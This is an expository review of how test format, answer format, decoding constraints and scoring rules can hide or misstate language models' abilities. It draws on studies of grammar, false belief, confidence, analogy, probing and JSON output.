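The probability a language model assigns to a sentence can be measured without asking the model a question. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared this measure with asking questions. One of their items is the pair mentioned earlier, "every child has studied" and "every child have studied".

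Both sentences begin with "every child", so for the direct measure the ratio of their probabilities depends only on what follows:

P(has) / P(have) × P(studied after "has") / P(studied after "have")

Suppose a test compares the probabilities a model assigns to "every child has studied" and "every child have studied". After "every child", the model gives "has" a probability of 0.08 and "have" 0.002, a ratio of 40. It then gives "studied" a probability of 0.010 after "has" and 0.008 after "have", a ratio of 1.25. The grammatical sentence is therefore 50 times as probable (40 × 1.25), and the model passes.

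For the other measure, the researcher shows the model both sentences, numbered 1 and 2, asks for the number of the one that is better English, and compares the probabilities of the two digits. The model now has to interpret the request, compare two sentences in the prompt and connect the better one to its number. Suppose that it gives "1" a probability of 0.60 and "2" 0.30 when the grammatical sentence comes first, and 0.50 and 0.40 when it comes second. "1" is more probable both times, so the model gets one right and one wrong, the same as guessing. But "2" became more probable, and "1" less probable, when the grammatical sentence moved to second place, so the model has some sensitivity to the grammar, which the score misses because of the model's bias toward "1".

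Both methods read probabilities, so the difference between them comes from the question, not from how the model writes its answer. Hu and Levy compared the methods on four tasks. In one, the model predicted a sentence's last word. In another, it chose the more plausible of two last words, such as whether an archer released an arrow or an interview. The other two tested grammar with 735 pairs of sentences. One showed the model a single sentence at a time and asked whether it was good English, and the other showed both sentences together. The researchers tried three wordings of the question on six models, three from Google's Flan-T5 family and three from OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

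The direct measure did best, with a few exceptions in the word tasks. Models that scored above chance on the grammar questions did better when they saw both sentences than when they judged each alone. The further a question was from predicting the next word, the less its results agreed with the direct measure. Hu and Levy concluded that failing such a question is not conclusive evidence that a model lacks a piece of grammatical knowledge.

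Hu and Levy also suggested a way to apply the distinction between competence and performance to language models, treating the probabilities a model assigns to sentences as its competence and its answers to questions as its performance. The linguist Roni Katzir had argued that the distinction does not apply to these models, because a person who makes a grammatical slip may correct it given more time, while extra time does not help a language model. Hu and Levy pointed out that worked examples, or room to write out some reasoning, can correct a model's answers.

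That proposal relies too heavily on the probabilities. "Child has" is far more common than "child have", so a program that only counted how often words appear side by side would pass this item. It would fail on another of Hu and Levy's examples, "the keys to the cabinet", where the verb must agree with "keys" and not with the nearer noun. Measuring probabilities directly removes the demands added by the question, but only well-chosen sentences can show that the model uses grammar rather than a simpler cue.

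### The gap in smaller models

If auxiliary demands hide abilities, they should do so most in subjects with little capacity to spare, such as young children. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, looked for this pattern in 13 base models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, the numbers set during training. They compared a harder and an easier test method in four areas. In word prediction and grammar, the harder method was a question and the easier one was the direct measure. In digit-pattern completion and puzzles with a tempting wrong answer, the harder method required the model to produce an answer, while the easier one required it only to give the correct answer a higher probability than the alternatives. In one such puzzle, a chair and a coat cost $13 together and the chair costs $10 more than the coat, so the coat costs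 $1.50, not $3.

Except in word prediction, they measured the difference between methods in log odds:

gap = ln[p₁ / (1 − p₁)] − ln[p₂ / (1 − p₂)]

Here p₁ is accuracy with the easier method and p₂ is accuracy with the harder one. A small model that scores 80 and 50 per cent has a gap of 1.39, while a large one that scores 95 and 90 per cent has a gap of 0.75.

Larger models had smaller gaps, and the relationship was statistically significant in every area except the puzzles. Of the other areas, it was weakest in grammar (p = 0.046), where the gap hardly changed with size in two model families, Pythia and OLMo. Hu and Frank also tested one model, OLMo 7B, at ten points in its training. It performed well earlier when tested with the easier methods, so someone using only the harder ones would have thought the abilities appeared later.

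In the two tests that compared producing an answer with choosing one, a model can show a large gap without any hidden ability, because guessing picks the correct one of two answers half the time but almost never produces it. The smallest Pythia model's gap on the puzzles was infinite, presumably because it produced no correct answers. The small models gave the correct answer slightly more probability than the tempting one, but gave some unusual answer much more than either, so crediting them for that preference seems generous. The case for hidden ability is better in grammar and word prediction, which avoid this problem. In grammar, guessing scores 50 per cent with both methods, and in word prediction, Hu and Frank compared probabilities instead of right and wrong answers.

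### False belief without a question

More recent studies have applied the direct measure to Maxi's problem. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) uses 192 passages. In one, David puts some wine in the garage and goes out, and Marta moves it to the fridge. The passage ends with "David thinks the wine is in the", and the researchers compare the probabilities of "garage" and "fridge". In other versions, David sees Marta move the wine, or the last sentence says that he looks for it.

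Trott and colleagues tested 41 openly available models, of which 14 reliably distinguished what David knew from what he didn't. The models' average accuracy was 56.4 per cent and the best scored 74.5 per cent, compared with 82.7 per cent for 613 people on the same passages. Asking 21 models trained to follow instructions a question instead slightly raised their average accuracy, from 59.4 to 62 per cent, whereas Hu and Levy found the opposite effect for grammar. How demanding a format is depends partly on the subject being tested. These models had been trained to answer questions, so a question may add no demand for them, while an unfinished sentence may.

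The results of the direct measure also depended on wording, not just on David's belief. Like people, models chose the old location more often when the sentence said "David thinks" than when it said he was looking for the wine. Saying that someone "thinks" something often suggests that they are wrong, and a model can learn that from ordinary text.

Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026), in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, found that this hint, the word "thinks", could account for much of a model's apparent success. They followed two families of models through training. At the end of the main training stage, only the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 models did better than chance when the character's belief was false, and they did worse than chance if the sentence didn't say "thinks". Later training to follow instructions improved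 the larger model's results without the hint.

Rivière and colleagues also asked about the character who moves the object. Marta always knows where the wine is, so the answer should always be the fridge. Yet the 13-billion-parameter model leaned towards the garage when David had a false belief, and the word "thinks" also affected its answer. It had apparently registered that someone in the story was mistaken, but not who. This makes it hard to interpret its earlier success as understanding David's mind. *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?* (2022), an earlier study of GPT-3, pointed out that a language model's success can be interpreted in two ways. It may show that the model tracks beliefs, as researchers often conclude when an infant or an animal passes, or it may show that the test is a poor measure of that ability.

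More help can sometimes bring out a correct answer when direct measurement does not. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) tests models on beliefs about beliefs. Ben thinks a cup is blue, Anna knows that it is red, and the model must complete a sentence about what Anna thinks Ben thinks. Guessing between the two colours would score 50 per cent, but the base model Qwen2.5-7B scored 9 per cent because it nearly always gave the cup's true colour. The version trained to follow instructions scored 94 per cent. Worked examples raised the base model's score only to 11 per cent, but a prompt that took it through the steps, first Ben's belief and then Anna's view of it, raised it to about 100 per cent.

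Steele and colleagues, who call these results preliminary, conclude that the base model already had the ability but the plain test didn't elicit it. That is possible, but the correct answer about Anna is always the same colour as the correct answer about Ben. Once the prompt has led the model to answer "blue" for Ben, it can pass by repeating the word. A story in which Anna is wrong about what Ben believes would test whether the model does more than repeat its earlier answer.

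In their experiments with a smaller model of 3 billion parameters, the same kind of help had different effects on two tasks. Four worked examples enabled the model to infer, with 87 per cent accuracy, what a character believed from what the character had seen. But when a story stated both a belief and the contrary truth, examples only taught the model to answer according to the order of the sentences. These results suggest that the plain test had hidden the first ability, and that the model lacked the second, at least with this much help.

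### Confidence in words and in probabilities

The same comparison is possible for a model's confidence. In *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave 54 openly available models a set of psychological tasks, including general-knowledge questions with two possible answers. The models also rated their confidence in each answer. The researchers scored these ratings by the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. Uninformative ratings score 0.5 and perfect ones score 1.

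People scored 0.714 and the models 0.573, but this gap may come from asking models to rate their confidence rather than from models having little idea when they are right. Hou and colleagues then reran the 51 models that answer without first writing out reasoning, and measured confidence by the probability each gave its chosen answer. In the 41 models with enough usable data, this measure scored 0.763, compared with 0.569 for the ratings. The researchers chose the cut-off for "enough" after seeing the data, but a looser one that admitted 48 models still gave 0.705, about the same as people.

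The model's output probabilities therefore contain information about which answers are right, though most models fail to express it when asked. It is less clear whether this counts as knowing when one is right. If a person hesitates before wrong answers but insists that she is equally sure of all her answers, her hesitation can help an observer spot the wrong ones but may not help her. Hou and colleagues say that neither measure shows that a model uses its confidence to control what it does.

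A betting task shows how a response that seems simple can add its own demand. The models classified strings of letters and bet one or two sweets on each answer. Of the 54 models, 37 always bet the same amount. One of them, Gemma 3 27B, classified 86.7 per cent of the strings correctly but always made the low bet. When the researchers replaced the amounts with the letters A and B, and switched which letter stood for which amount, most models kept choosing the same letter, so their bets reflected a preference for a label more than confidence in their answers.

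### Three kinds of auxiliary factor

Millière and Rathkopf distinguish three reasons, other than a missing competence, that a language model can fail. The first is the extra task demand described so far. One of their examples is a study that compared people and models on sentences with several nested clauses. People did better, but they had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received only the sentences. When Andrew Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better.

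The second kind is a limit on how much computation the model may do before answering. Reasoning models do better on hard mathematics when they may write more before they answer, but that also changes what they write. Jonas Geiping and colleagues (2025) separated the effect of computation from that of the text with an experimental model that repeats some of its internal processing without producing any text. In one item, someone put glow sticks in jars and had to get larger jars because something was too big. The model favoured "jars" as the missing word after a few repetitions and "glow sticks" after more. The question hadn't changed, so its wording can't have caused the first failure. That failure is still informative for someone who needs a quick answer and wants to know what the model can do with few repetitions.

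The third kind, which Millière and Rathkopf call mechanistic interference, happens when one process inside the network disrupts another. The evidence comes from small Transformers that learn to add on a clock face, where 9 + 5 makes 2. Such a network first memorises the sums it sees in training. It then gradually develops a general method that works, but it still fails tests on new sums until the memorised answers fade. Researchers found this by examining the network's internal computations, and rewording the question would not have revealed it.

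### Is counting part of analogy?

Researchers often disagree about whether a demand is auxiliary. Taylor Webb and colleagues reported in 2023 that GPT-3 matched or beat the average person on several kinds of analogy, including puzzles with strings of letters. For example, if "a b c" changes to "a b d", then "i j k" should change to "i j l", because the last letter moves one place forward in the alphabet.

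Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell (2024) suspected that models relied on having seen many puzzles of this sort. They shuffled the alphabet and gave the new order in the prompt. If the order begins d, k, a, p, t, m, r and "d k a" changes to "d k p", then "p t m" should change to "p t r". People did fairly well, while the models did much worse. Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy.

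Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled puzzles also require counting. A model can't keep its place by moving a finger along the list, so it has to work out each letter's position, and models were known to count badly. GPT-4 did much better when it could write and run a program to do the counting. On this view, it understood the analogy but miscounted the letters' positions.

Millière and Rathkopf discuss this dispute as a possible case of an auxiliary demand. They call a demand auxiliary if it is conceptually independent of the ability in question, and say that it matters only if it makes performance worse. They also warn against judging a demand by how easy it is for people, since people too must keep track of positions in the shuffled alphabet but hardly notice doing so.

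By this standard, counting is auxiliary to seeing that two changes are alike. A listener can hear that a melody has gone up by the same amount twice without being able to name the notes. But Lewis and Mitchell were interested in whether the models could reason by analogy with unfamiliar material, and navigating that material is plausibly part of doing so. The dispute is therefore partly about what "analogical reasoning" includes. The finding itself is that GPT-4 could solve the shuffled puzzles when it had a program to count for it, and did badly without one.

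Further tests could settle the part of the disagreement that is about facts. A tester could ask only for the letter two places after "k" in the shuffled alphabet. A model that fails this but solves the same analogies in the ordinary alphabet probably has a problem with counting. Lewis and Mitchell found that the models could usually name the next letter in the shuffled order, which counts somewhat against Webb's explanation, though taking one step is easier than keeping track of several. Another test would list each letter with its successor in the prompt. If the model still failed, difficulty with counting would no longer be a good explanation.

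### Probes

Researchers can also look for an ability without relying on the model's output. As text passes through a language model, each layer represents each token as a long list of numbers, called its activations. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some piece of information from these numbers. To build one for parts of speech, a researcher runs many sentences through the model, records the activations for each word, labels the word as a noun, a verb and so on, and trains the probe to predict the labels. For each label, the simplest kind of probe learns one weight per number and adds up the weighted numbers to get a score. The researcher then tests the probe on new sentences. If the probe labels these words accurately, the activations contain information about parts of speech, even if the model answers questions about nouns incorrectly.

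But the probe can also learn the labels itself. If "cat" is always a noun in the training sentences, the probe only has to recognise "cat" and remember the label. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks to detect this. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, so that "cat" might always be a 7 and "run" always a 3. A language model cannot have learned these labels, because the researchers made them up. A probe that gets them right must have memorised them from its own training.

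Hewitt and Liang called the difference between a probe's accuracy on the real task and on the control task its selectivity. Suppose two probes each label 97 per cent of words correctly by part of speech, but one gets 71 per cent of the random labels right and the other 92 per cent. Their selectivity is 26 and 5 percentage points, so the second probe's success is much weaker evidence about the language model. In their experiments, simple probes were generally more selective than more complex ones of similar accuracy. Making a test easier usually involves a trade-off. Here, a more powerful probe is less likely to miss information that is in the model, but more likely to learn the task itself.

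In *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects*, He, Nie and colleagues (2025) used probes and pairs of sentences that differ in one respect to argue that Hu and Levy's standard, sentence probabilities, may not accurately measure a model's linguistic competence either. Training models to follow instructions improved their performance but barely changed what the probes found. This fits the idea that such training makes existing knowledge easier to express. However, this interpretation assumes that what a probe can extract is what the model knows.

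Even a selective probe shows only that the information is present, and the model may not use it. Steele and colleagues found such a case in their experiments with cups. In one model, a simple probe perfectly distinguished colour words in statements of belief from those in statements of fact. To find out what the model used, they copied a small part of its activations from one story to another and checked whether its answer changed. The part that determined which colour it gave worked almost equally well for questions about belief and about fact, so it didn't distinguish between them. That distinction depended on activity at the end of the question. When they removed this activity in two models, correct answers about beliefs fell to zero. This is stronger evidence than a probe can give, because it shows that the models' answers depended on that activity.

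## The same question with different answer formats in language models

A tester can check whether an answer format hides an ability by keeping the question the same and changing only the kind of answer the test accepts. Ding and Zhang (2026) did this in *Causal Tongue-Tie* with questions about cause and effect, and also trained probes on the models' activations. Each question follows a short story that contradicts common sense, such as one in which smoking prevents lung cancer, so a model has to answer from the story rather than from what it learned in training.

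### Yes, an arrow or a letter

Ding and Zhang gave 80 such questions to nine open models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. When asked to answer yes or no, the models were right 35 to 52.5 per cent of the time, which is no better than guessing. The probes, which were trained on stories that agree with common sense and tested on the 80 that don't, recovered the right answer at least 96.9 per cent of the time, compared with 64 to 69 per cent for control probes trained on arbitrary labels. Ding and Zhang concluded that a model can encode the right answer and fail to express it.

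They then kept the stories and changed the answer slot at the end of the prompt. One slot asked for a yes or no to "Did c cause e?", where c and e stand for the two events. Another asked whether c was a "real" cause. A third had the model choose between the arrows c → e and e → c, and a fourth offered the same two arrows as options A and B. These are the percentages of correct answers for two sizes of one model:

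| Answer slot | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no, "real" cause | 11.3 | 23.7 |
| Yes or no, cause | 26.3 | 68.8 |
| Arrow | 71.3 | 97.5 |
| Lettered arrows | 98.8 | 100 |

Another table in the paper gives a different yes/no score for the smaller model, 17.5 per cent. There, the model favoured "no" rather than being undecided. It gave "yes" an average probability of only 0.20, and on 41 per cent of the questions it put over 97 per cent of the probability on a single answer, usually "no". The model's base version also did badly with yes or no and perfectly with lettered arrows, so training to follow instructions did not create the difference.

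The rise from 26 to 99 per cent is weaker evidence than it looks that the yes/no format hides an ability, because the correct lettered option was always A, and a model that always chose A would have scored 100 per cent. Swapping the options on half the questions would have ruled this out. There is some evidence against a general preference for A. When Ding and Zhang offered "Yes, c causes e" as option A and "No, c does not cause e" as option B, Qwen2.5-7B scored below 40 per cent, although A was again always correct.

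Using letters barely raised the score when the options still meant yes and no, so most of the improvement probably came from asking the model to choose an arrow showing which way the effect runs. But that is a different question from whether one thing causes another. In the smoking example, the effect runs from smoking to cancer both in the story and in real life, so a model can choose the right arrow without accepting anything unusual in the story. If smoking prevents cancer, "no" is also a reasonable answer to "Did smoking cause lung cancer?", but the comparison of answer slots counts only "yes" as correct.

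The evidence from probing models' activations is also mixed. Ding and Zhang acknowledge that the probe's labels were partly confounded with the form of the question, and they rely more on a stricter test, with problems written to separate direct causes from common causes and mere correlation. The probe for Qwen2.5-14B got all of these problems right, but so did the model when it answered yes or no. The best-controlled test therefore shows that the activations contained the information, but not that the yes/no format kept the model from using it.

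Another experiment used 42 questions that Qwen2.5-7B had answered wrongly. For each one, the model's final-layer activations at the last token were replaced with those from a matched question it had answered correctly. The model then answered 24 of the 42 correctly, compared with 13 when the activations came from a random question. But a model computes its next token from these activations, so replacing them gives it the other question's answer. The result does not show that the model already encoded the answer to the original question.

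### Linking answers to letters

To answer a multiple-choice question by letter, a model must work out the answer and then match it to the right letter. In 2022 Joshua Robinson and colleagues tested the second step by presenting the same question with its options in different orders. A model that can match letters to options should pick the same option each time. Models differed greatly in how consistently they did so, and some that did badly with letters did better when the researchers compared the probabilities the models assigned to the text of each answer.

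A small base model may score near the 25 per cent expected from guessing on questions with four lettered options, but well above that when the tester compares the probabilities the model gives to the four answer texts. OLMES, a standard for testing language models that researchers at the Allen Institute for AI proposed in 2024, therefore uses both methods and keeps the better score for each model and task. Larger models usually do at least as well with letters, so a lettered test alone can make a gradual improvement across model sizes look like the sudden appearance of knowledge.

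### Requesting a format and enforcing it

Programs that use language models often need the answer in JSON, a text format that labels each piece of information so that software can find it. A reply to a simple sum might be `{"reasoning": "3 × 4 = 12", "answer": 12}`. A description of the required labels and their contents is called a schema. A developer can put the schema in the prompt and hope that the model follows it, or can enforce it with the decoder, the software that picks each token. Before each choice, the decoder rules out every token that would break the format. It then divides the probability of each remaining token by Z, the total probability of all the tokens it still allows:

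P(token, enforced) = P(token) / Z

Ruling out tokens can help a model give the correct answer. In the earlier example about the capital of Australia, the model failed because it began with "The". If the decoder allows only "Canberra" (0.30) and "Sydney" (0.05), the probability of "Canberra" rises to 0.30 / 0.35, or about 0.86.

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, show that this holds generally for the answer itself. The probability of a correct answer with several tokens becomes

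P(answer, enforced) = P(answer) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Zₙ)

Z is never greater than 1, so enforcing the format cannot make the correct answer less likely, provided the format permits that answer. But the proof holds only if the model has already done the same reasoning with and without enforcement. It no longer applies if the format also covers the reasoning, because the decoder may then rule out the words the model would have used to start its reasoning.

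Asking for a format in the prompt can also change the model's reasoning, even before the decoder rules out any tokens. Researchers can separate this effect from the effect of enforcing the format by testing a model three times on the same problems, first with a free answer, then with a request for JSON, and finally with the same request and an enforced format. The drop from the first score to the second is due to the request, and the drop from the second to the third is due to enforcement.

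Asking for JSON can affect a model's answers even when the question requires no reasoning. *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026) reports that, for prompts such as "Name a tree", models gave less varied answers in formats like JSON than in prose. Only six of the 44 models showed a clear change individually.

### The cost of the request

The dispute about accuracy goes back to *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024). Zhi Rui Tam and colleagues asked for two labelled fields, one for the reasoning and one for the answer, and found that models reasoned less accurately in restricted formats. Many researchers then blamed the decoder and looked for better ways to enforce a format. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) tested whether the decoder was the main problem.

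Six open models, with 3 billion to 32 billion parameters, answered competition mathematics problems, graduate-level science questions and logic puzzles. They answered either freely or in JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX, with and without enforcement of the format during decoding. Six models, three sets of problems, four formats and two ways of decoding make 144 comparisons with free answers. Accuracy was significantly lower in the required format in 72 comparisons and significantly higher in four. If formats made no difference, a 5 per cent significance test would produce about seven significant results by chance, roughly half in each direction. Chance could therefore explain the four gains but not the 72 losses.

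Most of the loss in accuracy appeared when Lee and colleagues requested a format without enforcing it. Average accuracy was 61.5 per cent with free answers, 57.3 per cent when they requested a format and 55.7 per cent when they enforced it. Of the 39 combinations of model, problem set and format with a significant effect, 36 showed it when the format was merely requested, and the other three only when it was enforced.

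Formatted answers were usually shorter, by a median of 162 tokens, and answers were most likely to go from right to wrong when they became much shorter or much longer. This suggests that asking for a format often changes how much working the model writes. When the models answered freely and then put that answer into the required format, accuracy improved significantly in 42 of 72 comparisons and fell in two. Letting the models reason in a separate section before the formatted answer also helped, but it lowered accuracy in 11 of 72 comparisons.

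When the prompt only requested a format, the average score fell by only about four points, but many individual answers changed. Models gave wrong answers to 24.1 per cent of the questions they had answered correctly in free text. That is about 15 in every 100 questions overall, so roughly 11 in every 100 must have gone from wrong to right. Some of these answers would probably have changed even if the models had answered the questions again in the same format. A single wrong answer in JSON is therefore poor evidence that a model can't solve that problem.

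When a format was only requested, three recent closed models scored slightly higher than when they answered freely, averaged over all tasks and formats. Claude Haiku 4.5 gained 1.2 points, and Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4-nano each gained 2.5. The older GPT-5-nano lost 5.2. Enforcing a format could still lower scores sharply. GPT-5.4-nano solved 88.9 per cent of the mathematics problems when it answered freely, about 86 per cent when asked for XML, and 29.5 per cent when the decoder enforced XML. Instead of calculating, it often filled the answer field with a statement that it would go on to solve the problem. It did not have this problem with enforced JSON, perhaps because its developers had trained it mostly on that format.

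### Claude Haiku and a long form

A second study seems to contradict the good result for Claude Haiku 4.5. In *Capacity, Not Format*, Fan (2026) gave four closed models 100 hard competition problems. Haiku's accuracy fell from 88.7 per cent with ordinary step-by-step reasoning to 52.5 per cent with JSON. GPT-4o-mini's fell from 62.3 to 34.3 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's stayed at about 89 per cent.

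Differences between the prompts explain most of the contradiction. Lee and colleagues had asked for only the reasoning and the answer. Fan's 1,774-character schema required the model to restate the problem, estimate its difficulty, list each quantity with its unit and role, describe likely mistakes, check every step and suggest another method before giving the answer. To test whether this extra work was the problem, Fan asked for the same information in ordinary prose. Haiku then scored 80.7 per cent and GPT-4o-mini 53.7. The extra work therefore lowered each model's score by about eight points, and doing it in JSON lowered Haiku's by another 28 and GPT-4o-mini's by another 19.

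Shorter schemas lowered scores much less. With one field for reasoning and one for the answer, Haiku scored 90.3 per cent and GPT-4o-mini 58.3, about the same as without JSON. This agrees with Lee and colleagues' result for Haiku. With a somewhat longer schema, Haiku still scored 86 per cent, but GPT-4o-mini dropped to 47.1.

Much of Haiku's loss came from an output limit of 2,048 tokens. Haiku reached the limit in 49 of 100 answers with the long schema, and 45 of those were wrong. When Fan raised the limit to 8,192 tokens, only 2 per cent of Haiku's answers were cut off and its accuracy rose to 84 per cent. That is higher than its score with the prose prompt, so there is little reason to think that JSON itself made Haiku reason badly. On problems both models solved when answering freely, Sonnet used a median of 94 tokens, compared with Haiku's 665, so it had more room to complete the schema.

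The 2,048-token limit does not explain GPT-4o-mini's loss, because none of its answers reached that length and a higher limit raised its score only from 34 to 36 per cent. Fan suggests that keeping track of brackets, fields and quotation marks uses some of the limited capacity the model needs for the mathematics. That would explain why longer schemas did more harm, but it is a guess, because the longer schemas also changed what the model had to write and in what order. Fan acknowledges that the experiment did not vary these features separately.

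Reasoning first and formatting later recovered about 80 per cent of the accuracy lost to JSON for Haiku and 87 per cent for GPT-4o-mini. Haiku scored 54.3 per cent when it reasoned inside the long JSON form, 82 per cent when it wrote its solution first, and 89 per cent without JSON. The comparison is not quite fair, because the form it filled in afterwards was much shorter, and Haiku had done just as well when it reasoned inside a short form. The evidence for formatting later is better for GPT-4o-mini, which scored 56.7 per cent when it reasoned first and 47.1 per cent when it filled in a form of moderate length as it went along.

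It is less certain that stronger models are unaffected. When Fan later repeated the test of Sonnet with the long schema, it scored 60 and 63 per cent instead of 93, while its scores in the other formats hardly changed. Fan attributes this to a change in Anthropic's service, not to the format. But because the drop was limited to the long schema, there is still reason to doubt that Sonnet handles it reliably. Claude Opus 4.7, a larger model, dropped from 96.2 to 91 per cent on 133 competition problems, but this difference could be due to chance.

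Haiku's false negative rate at the lower limit can be roughly estimated from these results. If it could also solve every problem it solved in JSON when the format was unrestricted, then in JSON it failed about 41 per cent of the problems within its ability (1 − 52.5 / 88.7). With the limit raised, the same calculation gives about 5 per cent.

### The case against the decoder

Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, concludes that enforcing an answer format lowers accuracy more than requesting it does, the opposite of what Lee and colleagues concluded. Verma tested three open models on 200 school-level mathematics problems, with five runs each. The table below compares these results with two from Lee and colleagues, who used harder problems. All figures are percentages of correct answers.

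| Study | Model | Free answer | JSON requested | JSON enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verma | Qwen3-8B | 90.9 | 95.1 | 93.9 |
| Verma | gpt-oss-20b | 73.8 | 79.5 | 75.1 |
| Verma | Llama-3.1-8B | 83.9 | 80.5 | 55.2 |
| Lee and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 84.0 | 74.9 | 68.4 |
| Lee and colleagues | SmolLM3-3B | 67.4 | 55.5 | 44.6 |

Verma's conclusion depends almost entirely on Llama, which lost 25.3 points when the decoder enforced JSON. The other two models did slightly better with enforced JSON than with free answers. Llama's drop is too large to be chance on 200 problems, but one model's result isn't enough to establish what usually happens. The chapter also doesn't specify whether the enforced schema had a field for reasoning. If it didn't, Llama may have written out its reasoning when it was only asked for JSON, but been unable to when the decoder enforced it.

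The two studies' results also differ less than their conclusions suggest. Lee and colleagues' averages cover several formats and subjects, while Verma tested only JSON and mathematics. For JSON and mathematics, requesting the format lowered the scores of Lee and colleagues' six models by 6.6 points on average, and enforcing it lowered them by another 4.3. The request still had the larger effect, but the effect of enforcement was not minor. Qwen3-8B appears in both studies and lost accuracy only on the harder problems. This fits Fan's finding that JSON made little difference on school-level mathematics, where all four models scored at least 90 per cent without it.

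Nguyen and colleagues tested eleven open models and found that enforcing the required format matched or improved accuracy when the prompt and the format stayed the same. In one experiment, six Qwen models had to join the last letters of several names, and a second model then extracted the answer from their reasoning. Enforcing the format of the extracted answer raised accuracy by about three to six points. These gains are hard to compare with Verma's losses, because the reasoning was already complete when the format was enforced and the decoder also used information about what a valid answer looks like.

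The scoring method can also change the result. Nguyen and colleagues marked a correct answer wrong if their software could not extract it, so enforcing the format raised scores simply by making answers extractable. Lee and colleagues looked for the answer even when the format was broken. In their experiments, enforcing the format raised the share of properly formatted replies from 55.7 to 92.2 per cent without improving accuracy.

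The models' training may matter too. Schall and de Melo, in *The Hidden Cost of Structure*, compared 11 models and found that base models often did better when the decoder enforced an answer format, while models trained to follow instructions often did worse on tasks that required them to write an answer. A base model may not produce the form of answer the tester wants unless the decoder enforces it. Restricting the output can do more harm to a model that has learned to write out its reasoning.

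Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models*, used causal inference, a set of methods for separating the effect of one factor from others that change with it. According to Fan, they found no causal effect of the format in 43 of 48 scenarios. This is a reason not to blame JSON for every drop in accuracy, since a request for JSON often comes with other new instructions. But it does not show that formats are harmless everywhere. Lee and colleagues found a significant change in 41 of 48 comparisons on mathematics, but in only 7 of 48 on science questions. They had only 198 science questions, compared with 500 mathematics problems, which makes a loss of a few points in science harder to detect.

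The best-supported claim is that asking for a format makes open models of up to 32 billion parameters do worse on hard problems. Enforcing the format can lower performance much more in particular cases, such as Llama with JSON or GPT-5.4-nano with XML, but nobody has shown that it usually does. An evaluator who sees a model fail in JSON can check both explanations by running the same problems once with no required format and once with JSON requested but not enforced.

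### Answers without written reasoning

A format is most likely to lower scores on hard problems when it keeps a language model from writing out its steps before answering. Written steps help because the model computes each new token from the text so far, including those steps. A format that accepts only the final number rules them out, and one that puts the answer field before the reasoning field makes them come too late to affect the answer.

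Fan found a large effect of this kind in GPT-4o, a bigger relative of GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o solved 56.3 per cent of the hard mathematics problems when it could reason freely, but only 17 per cent when told to reply with only a JSON object containing the answer. Adding a reasoning field to the object raised the score to 58.7 per cent, so JSON syntax was not the obstacle. Haiku and Sonnet scored about 90 per cent even with the answer-only prompt, but they may have written out some working, since nothing enforced the instruction.

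Function calling can also lower a model's score. The model replies by filling in the inputs of a function that another program will run, such as a function that submits an answer. Fan gave GPT-4o-mini the same 100 problems with different answer formats. It solved 60 per cent when it could answer freely and 51 per cent when the only requirement was valid JSON, a difference that could be chance. It solved 10 per cent when it had to call a function.

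When forced to call the function, the model wrote no explanation before the function's inputs. It still produced a median of 328 tokens, so it was not limited to a single number, but it used 752 when answering freely. The experiment changed both the form of the reply and the room for reasoning, so it can't show how much each contributed. But when the function was optional, GPT-4o-mini called it on only eight of the 100 problems and solved 57 per cent overall. When it could reason first and call the function in a second turn, it solved 59 per cent, so calling a function was evidently not the main difficulty.

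A tester who saw only the forced calls might conclude that GPT-4o-mini can solve very few hard competition problems, which is false when the model is allowed to write out its working. The 10 per cent figure is still useful to a developer whose software forces the model to call a function immediately, because that software will get the lower accuracy.

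## Correct answers that the scoring rejects

A model can work out the right answer and write it down within its token limit, and still get no credit. Most benchmarks use a program to mark answers because human graders are slow and expensive. When the answer is short, the program usually finds it in the model's text, puts it into a standard form, and compares it with the answer key.

### Three ways to lose 1,728

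Suppose a model has to give the area in square inches of a board 48 inches long and 36 inches wide. It correctly replies, "The area is 1,728 square inches, or 12 square feet." If the scoring program takes the last number in the text, it extracts 12 and marks the answer wrong. A better rule finds "1,728", but a program that can't handle the comma may read this as 1. Removing the comma gives 1728, which still fails if the answer key is "1728 in²" and the program compares the two as text.

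The strictest comparison is exact match, which gives a point only if the answer is identical to the key. This works well for yes/no questions. *A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that a list of acceptable answers makes exact match less rigid, but someone has to compile the list, and no list could cover every good summary of an article. A looser rule also lets wrong answers through. If the program accepts any reply that contains the right number, a reply that mentions the number but rejects it will still pass.

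Lee and colleagues, who measured the cost of asking for JSON and other formats, found that their own scoring had exaggerated it. They first marked the competition mathematics problems with a program that could recognise many equivalent expressions. It nevertheless rejected "10%" where the key said "10", "x = 3, x = 5, x = 7" where it said "3,5,7", and "864" where it said "864 in²". They replaced it with a language model, GPT-5.4-nano, which read each reply and judged whether its answer was mathematically equivalent to the key. The counts they published for ten models, which had a format requested but not enforced, give these percentages of correct answers:

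| Format | Marked by the program | Marked by the judge model |
|---|---|---|
| Free answer | 80.3 | 83.5 |
| JSON | 74.4 | 78.7 |
| XML | 74.8 | 79.5 |
| Markdown | 71.9 | 82.3 |
| LaTeX | 73.9 | 79.6 |

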